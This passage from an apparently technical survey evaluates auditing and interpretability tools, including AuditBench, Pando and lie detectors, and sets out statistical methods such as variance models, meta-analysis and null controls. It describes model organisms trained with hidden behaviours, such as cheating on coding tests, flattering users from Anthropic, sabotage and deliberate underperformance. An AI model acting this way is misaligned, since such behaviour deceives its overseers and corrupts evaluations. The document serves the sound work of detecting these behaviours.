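After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the ten captured the behaviour. Each combination of model and configuration had 16 runs, for a total of 56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 audits.

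### Results by training method

The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The effect of adding a white-box tool, averaged over the five tools, differed between the four groups of models.

| Behaviour instilled with | Trained against confession with | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
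| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Each group has 14 models, so the average change over all 56 is within half a point of zero. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that white-box tools make no difference, and would miss a useful gain on one kind of model.

Much of the loss on KTO models comes from honesty steering, which cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, a loss of 13.2 points. It lost 11 points on the document models with supervised training, so its losses on the other three groups must average about 14. If it lost 14 points on each of them, the other four white-box tools averaged (5 × −3.5 + 14) / 4 = −0.9 points on the KTO document models, and −1.3 on the KTO transcript models. The default agent had only 224 runs in each group, so chance could easily produce differences of that size. The evidence therefore suggests that most white-box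 tools stop helping on KTO models, not that they do real harm.

Leaving out honesty steering also raises the average gain over the default on the easiest group, from 6.7 points to (5 × 6.7 + 11) / 4, or about 11 points, for the other four tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens, so most of this gain must have come from activation oracles and confession steering.

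Some of the difference between groups may also come from how the researchers tuned the tools. They chose steering strengths and filter thresholds using 12 of the 56 models, all with supervised training against confession, so the settings may suit KTO models less well. But six of the 12 were transcript models, and the tools added almost nothing on transcript models either.

The success of black-box tools also depended on how the target model was trained. Scaffolded text completion had the best overall average, at 58.0%. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document models, which implies an average of about 31% on the transcript models. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on document models with supervised training to 22.2% on transcript models with KTO. On the KTO transcript models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the default agent and none beat it by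 more than 2.1 percentage points, so an auditor who chose the tool with the best overall average would gain little or nothing on similar models.

### Results for single behaviours

The spread is wider still for individual behaviours. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation when the user discusses specific legislation. On the document model with supervised training, the default agent found it in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features, the agent found it in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Even here, SAEs did worse than activation oracles, which led to success in 14 runs, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools, which each led to success in 15. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used for tuning.

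In another behaviour, the target model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. The default agent rarely found it, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both with supervised training. When the target model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to test. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two cases to show that a tool can determine whether the agent succeeds, so the cases are not typical.

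Petri's reports lowered overall success by 4.6 percentage points, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but their effects on individual behaviours were large and went in both directions. For deferring to users who are wrong, they raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs, a gain of 37.5 points. For a behaviour that involves withholding information from users who might harm animals, they reduced it from 60 to 37, a loss of 36 points.

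For each tool, an auditor would want to know the mean gain, the share of models on which the tool made results worse, and the result on the worst model. Sheshadri and colleagues plot every tool's success on every model but give few of the values. They report that activation oracles and confession steering each beat the default agent on 8 of 14 behaviours. So even the two strongest white-box tools brought no gain on the other 6 (43%), and these were the models easiest to audit. The models and the agent are public, so other researchers can calculate all three figures by subtracting the default agent's success rate from the tool's on each model.

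### Pando, where the topic made little difference

*Pando*, by contrast, found no significant qualitative differences between the three topics. Its target models are 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to follow its own hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Every case lists ten facts, and the rule uses between one and four of them. The researchers also trained some models to give the true reason for their decisions and others to give a false reason based on facts outside the rule. The rest had no training in giving reasons.

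The investigator, a language model, sees the target model's decisions on ten random cases and one tool's output for the same cases. It writes down the rule it infers, and another language model applies that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of the target model's decisions on the new cases that the second model predicts correctly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The columns for one to four facts cover models not trained to give reasons.

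| Method | 1 fact | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking for the reason | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision. It improved accuracy in every column, by 2 to 7 points, while the logit lens made almost no difference. An analysis of the car models suggests why. For relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variance in its scores. For the logit lens, this explained only 2% of the variance, while whether the fact was, say, the colour or the brand explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what the case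 was about, which the investigator could already see.

The three topics were too similar to reveal much spread. They share a format, a base model, a training method and a way of generating rules, so little besides the vocabulary changes from cars to films. More substantive differences had much larger effects. Going from one fact to four lowered accuracy by about 37 points, and asking for the reason worked 8.7 points better when models gave true reasons than when they gave false ones.

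Averaging hides more variation. Each topic's score is a mean over many models with different rules, and such means can be close together even when the models are far apart. The 90% confidence intervals give a rough idea of the spread. If they come from the variation between models, as is usual, the standard deviation is the half-width times √n divided by 1.645. For rules with two facts, there are 60 models and the half-width without a tool is 4.9 points, which gives

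4.9 × √60 / 1.645 ≈ 23 points

The same calculation gives 16 points with relevance patching. Testing on only 90 cases can account for at most about 5 points, so accuracy did vary a lot between models, depending on the rule and on which ten decisions the investigator saw. The averages do not show whether relevance patching made predictions worse on some of those models. Similar averages across topics are therefore weak evidence that auditing tools perform consistently across target models.

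### What a tool shows and what an agent finds

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals useful information but does not improve an audit. They measured what each tool reveals by giving its output to a language model in a single prompt, outside an audit, and asking for ten guesses about the behaviour. They also counted the models on which at least 10% of a tool's outputs were strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the agent.

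A result in *Pando* helps to separate the tool's contribution from the agent's. It concerns an ideal investigator, who makes the best possible use of all the information available. For this investigator, the gain in accuracy from adding a tool satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the investigator already has. If the tool adds nothing, I is 0 and so is the gain. The gain cannot be negative, because an ideal investigator can always ignore the tool. So when an agent does worse with a tool than without it, the loss must come from how the agent uses the tool or divides its budget.

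Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why agents didn't get the full benefit of their tools. One was that agents left tools unused, as they did with text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. If a tool raised success by 30 points when used, but agents used it in only a third of runs, the measured gain would be 10 points.

Agents also followed false leads. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents used their budget investigating these faults. In runs where agents read Petri's summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often as in default runs. In half of these runs, they used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents almost never considered in default runs.

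In other runs the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or none. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for the cheating. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

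How researchers package a tool can matter more than which tool they choose. With ordinary text completion, the agent's success rate stayed at around 35%, while with the scaffolded version it reached 58.0%. Both give the agent the same kind of access to the target model, but the scaffolded version makes far more calls to it, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. A white-box tool might rank differently if it were scaffolded in a similar way, or if the investigator were more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

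A published success rate therefore applies only to the combination of tool, agent and packaging that was tested. Changing the agent means repeating the baseline too, because a stronger agent may find just by chatting what the tool used to reveal. Running the new agent with and without the tool on the same models shows how much the tool still adds.

### Whether model organisms are realistic

All these results come from models with deliberately instilled behaviours. A hidden behaviour that arose as a side effect of ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they instilled may be too easy to find, because earlier work found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations.

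The best tools may also depend on how the researchers made the models. Document models learned from text that describes the behaviour, so a tool that has them continue raw text can produce similar descriptions. User sampling worked on the Anthropic behaviour because the training conversations contained users from Anthropic. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary training would not have 40,000 training documents describing it, so these two tools might do much worse on it.

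Some model organisms may barely show their intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, which is a fairly weak requirement. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter, preregistered check to 13 of the smaller Qwen3-14B models from *AuditBench*. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the ordinary Qwen model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The main results above use Llama, so this doesn't overturn them, but an auditor who runs tools on the Qwen models could count a tool as failing when there was little to find.

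The training method can change what a tool reveals, even when two models show the behaviour equally often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) takes its name from this problem. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models with the same quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one had lost much of its ability to chat and tended to repeat itself. The logit lens revealed words related to the quirk more often in the other model. Across 19 models from the same collection, the logit lens worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

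Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained 80 of the car models from *Pando*. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and retraining with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, restored much of what was lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so its poor results in the original study may be partly due to this damage, though the correlation does not prove it.

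A larger experiment suggests that more realistic models can be either easier or harder to audit, so auditors can't adjust for realism in the same way every time. Wang and colleagues trained biases about patients' sex, age or race into copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and audited 163 models that showed them reliably. All three white-box tools they tried helped on the race bias, but steering made audits of the age bias less successful. They also used a tool similar to the logit lens to look for words related to each bias. It found more of these words for the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer for the sex bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40).

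Researchers can at least avoid unnecessary damage. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the model's weights W part of the way back to the base model:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

At q = 1 the model is fully trained, and at q = 0 it is the base model. On one model with the age bias, the behaviour was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it became too rare only at 0.6 or below. Reducing q also restored medical accuracy and made the model's written reasoning more like the base model's. A tool that works at q = 1 but fails at 0.8 may have been detecting damage from training.

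A realistic test set also needs models with no hidden behaviour. Every model in *AuditBench* has one and the agent always gives ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's own auditing methods. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, which made them easier to catch. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

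## Telling real differences from noise

*AuditBench* calculated each tool's success rate on each target model from 16 audits. If a tool's true success rate were 50% on two of the models, the gap between the two measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A 20-point gap could therefore easily arise by chance. Before asking why a method works better on one task or model than on another, it makes sense to check how much of the difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

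### The parts of a score

Suppose a researcher tests one method on several tasks and several target models, and repeats the test for each combination. The score on task t, model m and run r is

yₜₘᵣ = μ + aₜ + bₘ + cₜₘ + eₜₘᵣ

- μ is the overall mean.
- aₜ is the task effect, which is how much better or worse the method does on task t than on the average task, across all the models.
- bₘ is the model effect, the same thing for a target model across all the tasks.
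- cₜₘ is the interaction, which is how far the cell's true score differs from what the task and model effects would predict.
- eₜₘᵣ is measurement error, the gap between this run's score and the average of endless repeats.

If the effects are independent, the variance of a score is the sum of their four variances, σ²ₐ + σ²_b + σ²_c + σ²ₑ. The first three are heterogeneity and the last is noise.

The variances that matter depend on what will change. If a developer updates the model but still watches for the same kind of lie, the model effect and the interaction are both new, and their combined variance is σ²_b + σ²_c. If the developer keeps the model but expects new kinds of lie, the variance is σ²ₐ + σ²_c. Both sums include the interaction variance, so if it is large, good published scores for a task on other models are little help in predicting the score on the developer's own model.

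Here is a made-up example with two tasks, two models and two runs per cell.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Task 2 | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.84, 0.80 |

The overall mean is 0.81. Task 1 averages 0.85, so its effect is +0.04, and model A averages 0.80, so its effect is −0.01. Adding both effects to the overall mean predicts 0.84 for task 1 on model A. The actual mean for that cell is 0.88, so the interaction effect is +0.04. The means of the other three cells are also 0.04 above or below their predicted values.

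Some of that 0.04 could be luck, and the repeated runs show how much. The two runs in each cell differ by 0.04, so the error variance is 0.04² / 2 = 0.0008. With T tasks, M models and R runs per cell, the estimated interaction variance is

σ²_c = Σ ĉ² / [(T − 1)(M − 1)] − σ²ₑ / R

where ĉ is a cell's miss. Here this gives 4 × 0.04² / 1 − 0.0008 / 2 = 0.006, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. The interaction is well above the noise, although four cells can only give a very rough estimate of its size.

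With only the first run in each cell, the misses would have been 0.06. Each would be the sum of an interaction and an error, with no way to separate the two. A table with one score per cell can therefore show task and model effects, but not whether a surprising score reflects a real weakness or chance.

A repeat has to vary whatever would differ for the next user. Running a trained probe twice on the same examples gives the same score, so the error appears to be zero and variation from the choice of examples is counted as part of the interaction. Repeats with new test examples, new training data or a new random seed are better. Where data is scarce, bootstrapping each cell's examples can substitute for new ones, as it did for circuits. Ratio scores first need to be checked for near-zero denominators, because one such input can dominate the error term.

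For AUROC, there is a simple formula for the noise in a detector that is only guessing. With n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers, the standard deviation of its score is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of 0.092. Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all worded identically, which gives a standard error of 0.043. A useless detector would therefore usually score between 0.42 and 0.58 on their data.

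### Estimating the variation between tasks

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine clinical trials that differ in their patients and procedures. Their standard tool, random-effects meta-analysis, also works for one interpretability method tested on k tasks. It assumes that task i has a true score θᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that the measured score yᵢ equals θᵢ plus an error with standard error sᵢ. The quantity of interest is τ², the variance between tasks. When all the tasks use a single target model, τ² includes both the task effects and that model's interactions with the tasks.

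The calculation has five steps. The second step applies a widely used estimator by DerSimonian and Laird. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (Jackson and White, 2018) explains the weights in the third step.

1. Give each task the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², take the weighted mean ȳ, and compute Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)². If the tasks did not really differ, Q would be about k − 1.
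2. Estimate τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ], or 0 if this is negative. The share of the variation due to real differences is I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q, again with a minimum of 0.
3. Recompute the weights as wᵢ* = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The estimated mean is μ̂ = Σwᵢ*yᵢ / Σwᵢ*, with standard error SE = 1/√Σwᵢ*.
4. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is μ̂ ± t × √q × SE, where q = Σwᵢ*(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1) and t is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.
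5. The 95% prediction interval for the true score on a new, similar task is μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) recommends this version of the confidence interval, particularly when there are few studies. The prediction interval comes from *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009), which describes the k − 2 as a compromise.

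When every task has the same standard error s, the second step is to subtract s² from the variance of the measured scores. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten datasets, and each score has a standard error of 0.06. A dataset with twenty lies and twenty honest answers gives roughly that standard error at an AUROC of 0.85. Then τ² = 0.0144 − 0.0036 = 0.0108, so τ is about 0.10 and I² is 75%. The datasets really do differ, but by somewhat less than their measured scores do.

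I² is the share of the variation in one experiment's results that comes from real differences rather than noise. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how much the method's performance differs between tasks, which is τ. With a hundred lies and a hundred honest answers per dataset, the standard error would fall to about 0.03 and I² would rise to about 93%, but τ would still be 0.10.

The two intervals also measure different things. Higgins and colleagues showed this by comparing eight real trials with no detectable heterogeneity to 80 invented trials whose results varied widely. Both sets had the same mean, and they had the same standard error because the larger number of trials offset the greater variation. A reader who saw only the mean and its confidence interval could not tell which treatment had consistent effects.

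### Ten datasets, worked through

Suppose a lie detector gets these AUROCs on ten datasets, each large enough for the measurement error to be negligible:

0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.69, 0.63

The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.12. With negligible error, τ is simply 0.12 and SE is 0.12/√10 = 0.038. The t values are 2.262 for nine degrees of freedom and 2.306 for eight, so

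confidence interval = 0.85 ± 2.262 × 0.038 = 0.76 to 0.94

prediction interval = 0.85 ± 2.306 × √(0.12² + 0.038²) = 0.56 to 1.14

With more datasets, the confidence interval would shrink towards a single point, but the prediction interval would get no narrower than about 0.85 ± 0.24, because datasets would still differ from each other.

An AUROC of 1.14 is impossible. The formula produces one because it treats scores as symmetric around the mean, but a detector that averages 0.85 can gain at most 0.15 on a new dataset and can lose far more. The usual remedy is to do the calculation on the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit:

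logit(A) = ln[A / (1 − A)]

The ten logits range from 0.53 to 3.48, with a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.02. The same formulas give a prediction interval of −0.42 to 4.52. Applying A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) to each endpoint converts the interval back to AUROC.

| Scale of the calculation | Centre | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.56 to 1.14 |
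| Logit, converted back | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

On the logit scale, the confidence interval hardly moves, but the lower end of the prediction interval falls from 0.56 to 0.40, so the detector no longer seems almost certain to beat guessing on a new dataset. Under this model, the chance of a score below 0.7 is about 15%, and the chance of one below 0.5 is about 5%. The central value of 0.89 now estimates the score on a typical dataset rather than the average over all datasets.

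Snell and colleagues compared the original and logit scales for AUROC by simulating a model that predicts blood clots. Each simulation had 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients, so sampling error was tiny. When the strength of the predictor varied between studies, the distribution of AUROC was often skewed, most of all when the average was around 0.9. The logit transformation removed much of the skew and caused no problems where the original scale already worked well. On real data from 25 general practices, the prediction interval for a heart-disease risk score was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale. Snell and colleagues also cite an earlier case study in which the original scale fitted better, so plotting the scores on both scales is worthwhile.

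Converting AUROCs to logits creates two practical problems. An AUROC of 1 has an infinite logit, so it needs a small correction or a larger test set. The conversion also changes a standard error of s to about s / [A(1 − A)], where A is the AUROC. An error of 0.02 becomes 0.08 at an AUROC of 0.6 and 0.42 at 0.95, so datasets with near-perfect scores get less weight.

### What moves the scores of SAE features

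van der Ben and colleagues applied a variance model of this kind to automatic scores for descriptions of SAE features. Researchers use such scores to argue that one SAE design yields more interpretable features than another, which makes sense only if the design affects the scores more than incidental choices do. The study compared three designs and varied four other things: the text collection (four options), the random draw of examples (five), the language model that writes the descriptions (two) and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

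It used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The first two are the tests described earlier. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly also express the described concept. The table shows each source's share of the variance, in per cent.

| Target model | Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Describing model | Wording | SAE design |
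|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus-8B | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

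The four incidental choices together account for more variance than the SAE design in all eight rows. That comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets four sources against one and because some of the variation between text collections may be genuine. But the draw of examples, which is pure chance, alone accounts for more variance than the design in every row. The gap is smallest for detection on Apertus, at 17% against 15%, where the confidence intervals overlap.

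The differences between designs were also inconsistent across metrics. The largest was on Pythia, where the average simulation scores of two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing and 0.10 on purity. By comparison, the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 over the five draws, a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Comparing two designs using a different draw for each could therefore show a large difference that had nothing to do with the SAEs.

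That range is wider than luck in choosing examples separately for each feature can explain. Such luck would mostly cancel out over the 239 features, moving the average by only about 0.02 between draws. Something shared by all the features in a draw must also have changed. A shared shift alone would distort comparisons between papers but preserve the ranking of features within a draw. The rankings also changed between draws, so both the shared shift and the luck in choosing examples affected the scores.

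The variance model cannot separate the two because it has no interaction term and no error term, so any variation specific to one feature on one draw is counted under one of the named sources. The five shares in each row add up to about 100%, leaving no room for stable differences between features, so they describe only the variation that the experimenters introduced. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. The order of the shares by size is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

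Comparing two similar text collections helps to separate noise from real differences between collections. The Pile and C4 are both general web text, so a feature should score about the same on each. Yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance. Features that specialise in computer code or encyclopedia articles cannot explain this, so much of the variation attributed to text collection is probably noise as well. More generally, the amount of disagreement between two conditions that should agree shows how much to ignore between conditions that might not.

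Reading the descriptions would not reveal the problem. For one feature on Pythia, the five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore propose repeating the scoring on several draws as a stability check. The check passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

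Averaging over draws can rescue some scores. If a single draw has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of R draws has

ρ_R = Rρ / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

For detection, ρ is 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus, so reaching 0.5 would require averaging 5 draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. For simulation, ρ is effectively zero, so averaging cannot help.

### Null controls

Standard errors show how much a score would vary if someone repeated the measurement, but not what result the method would give if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

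The paper recommends running the whole method on a system that lacks the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights. Repeating this B times gives B null scores. If c of them are at least as high as the real score, then

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result can pass the usual 5% threshold even with this few. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

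In the first test, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was distinguishable from the random copies at a 5% threshold, meaning that at least five of the copies matched the real model at each layer.

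A random network can score well because information about the words survives a pass through random layers, and a probe can use it. In a second test, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input. Comparing a trained model with the null control shows what training added, so the control is the right baseline for a claim about what the model has learned. The source of the information matters less to a developer who only needs a working detector.

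Each null control removes something different, so the choice depends on the claim:

- Random weights throughout remove everything the network learned.
- Random layers on top of the trained word embeddings remove only the later processing. In a test on the locations of places, the embeddings of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. This fell to about 38% after random layers, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.
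- Shuffled labels leave the network alone but break the link between activations and answers. A score that stays high after shuffling points to a flaw in the analysis, such as the same examples appearing in both training and test data.

Several of these cost very little, because shuffling labels or rotating the activations at random needs no retraining of the target model.

Researchers can use a null control for spread as well as for averages. For the ten datasets, they shuffle the lie and honest labels within each one, record the standard deviation of the ten AUROCs, and repeat. With twenty lies and twenty honest answers per dataset, the standard deviation would typically be about 0.09 by chance alone, so a detector that averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.09 shows no sign of working on any of them.

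Shuffling labels overstates how much a working detector's AUROC would vary between datasets by chance, though, because AUROC is noisier near 0.5 than near 0.85, where the same sample size gives noise of about 0.06. A better control for this purpose keeps the labels and shuffles which dataset each answer belongs to, exchanging lies only with lies and honest answers only with honest answers. This preserves the detector's overall performance, so any remaining differences between datasets are noise. The scores first need to be made comparable across datasets, because shuffling mixes answers from datasets where scores run high with answers from datasets where they run low.

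### When more data leaves several answers

Some spread arises because different circuits can reproduce the same behavior equally well, rather than from measurement error or real differences between tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly when the experimenter sets B to 0. A circuit containing only B does the same when the experimenter sets A to 0, and so does a circuit containing both nodes, with neither set to 0.

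Even with unlimited data, two analysts could therefore publish perfectly faithful circuits with a Jaccard index of 0. In the variance model, their disagreement would look like an effect of the analyst's settings. Repeating the experiment would not remove it. Preferring smaller circuits would not remove it either, because A and B are interchangeable.

Forcing individual nodes to 1 would tell the circuits apart. If someone forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes fits. When different runs give different but equally good answers, trying a new intervention is therefore worthwhile before running more repeats. This is harder in large networks, because nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the candidates. Until someone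 finds one, the accurate result is the whole set of circuits that fit.

### Few tasks, chosen on purpose

A standard deviation estimated from a few datasets is very uncertain. If true scores follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.12 from ten datasets is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.22. From five datasets the range is 0.07 to 0.34, and from forty it is 0.10 to 0.15. Adding examples to each dataset does not narrow these ranges, so once the error within each dataset is reasonably small, a researcher with a fixed budget who wants to measure heterogeneity should usually add more datasets.

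An estimate of zero variance between tasks, or a finding of no significant variation, can just mean that there were too few tasks to detect any. Jackson and White reanalysed 12 small trials of a treatment for smoking, and three different estimators all put the between-trial variance at exactly 0. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.90, and a variance of 0.90 is a standard deviation of about 0.95, which is larger than the average effect.

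Prediction intervals have the same problem. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated meta-analyses with 3 to 100 studies and calculated how much of the true distribution each interval covered. A 95% interval is supposed to cover 95% on average, but with few studies, hardly any individual interval covered close to 95%. In one setting with five studies, one method's intervals averaged about 95%, but 60% of them covered more than 99% and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Intervals from the formula by Higgins and colleagues covered less than 95% even on average when there were few studies, and came close to 95% from about 15 studies if heterogeneity was large. With ten datasets, the lower end of 0.40 is best read as a warning that failure on a new dataset is plausible, not as a guarantee that 97.5% of scores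 will be higher.

Scores may also not follow a normal distribution. The detector described at the start, which scored 0.95 on eight tasks and 0.45 on two, has a standard deviation of 0.21 and a prediction interval of 0.34 to 1.36 on the original scale. Its score on a new task would probably be closer to 0.95 or 0.45 than to the centre of that interval. A plot of the ten scores would show this.

Researchers don't choose benchmark tasks at random, and a larger sample does not fix this. They include a kind of lie because it is easy to produce, seems dangerous, or was missed by earlier detectors. Higgins and colleagues point out that medical studies are not a random sample either, since each team designs its study in light of earlier ones. They rest the method on a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the true scores may differ but nobody can say beforehand which will be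 higher. If a developer has reason to think the next task is hard, such as deliberate underperformance in capability tests, the assumption fails and the interval will be too optimistic. The remedy is to estimate the mean and spread from similar tasks only, or to include the known difference in the model.

Related tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. If the ten datasets were five pairs of near-duplicates, the calculation should use k = 5. With the same standard deviation of 0.12, the lower end of the prediction interval on the original scale would fall from 0.56 to 0.43. The 56 target models in *AuditBench* combine 14 behaviours with four training recipes on one base model. They are enough to estimate how much a tool's success varies between behaviours and, roughly, between recipes. For base models k is 1, so the main results can't provide an interval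 for the tool's success on base models other than Llama.

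## Choosing which figures to report

Published results for an interpretability method should include the score for every cell, so readers can calculate whatever they need. Most readers will still remember only one or two summary figures, and the choice of figures can make the same method look dependable or unusable.

### Seven figures from one table

Suppose a team tests a probe on five kinds of lie in four target models, using 100 lies and 100 honest answers for each combination of kind and model. The team compares the probe with a baseline, a language model that reads only the text. For simplicity, the baseline has the same AUROC on all four models.

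| Kind of lie | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Role-play | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Concealed action | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

These 20 scores give the following figures.

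| Figure | How to calculate it | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by 20 | How good is the probe over an even mix of these cells? | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation | Add the squared distances from the mean, divide by 19 and take the square root | How far from the mean do cells tend to be? | 0.13 |
| Low quantile (here the 10th percentile) | Find the lowest score that at least a tenth of the cells do not exceed | How low does the score go in an unlucky cell? | 0.64 |
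| Average of the worst tenth | Average the two lowest scores | How bad is the bad end as a whole? | 0.58 |
| Worst group | Average each kind of lie and take the lowest | Which kind of lie is the probe worst at? | 0.70 |
| Share below a usable threshold | Count the cells under 0.80 | How often is the probe not good enough? | 30% |
| Share losing to the baseline | Count the cells where the baseline scores higher | How often would the simpler tool have been better? | 30% |

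Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores, which would make the 10th percentile 0.66.

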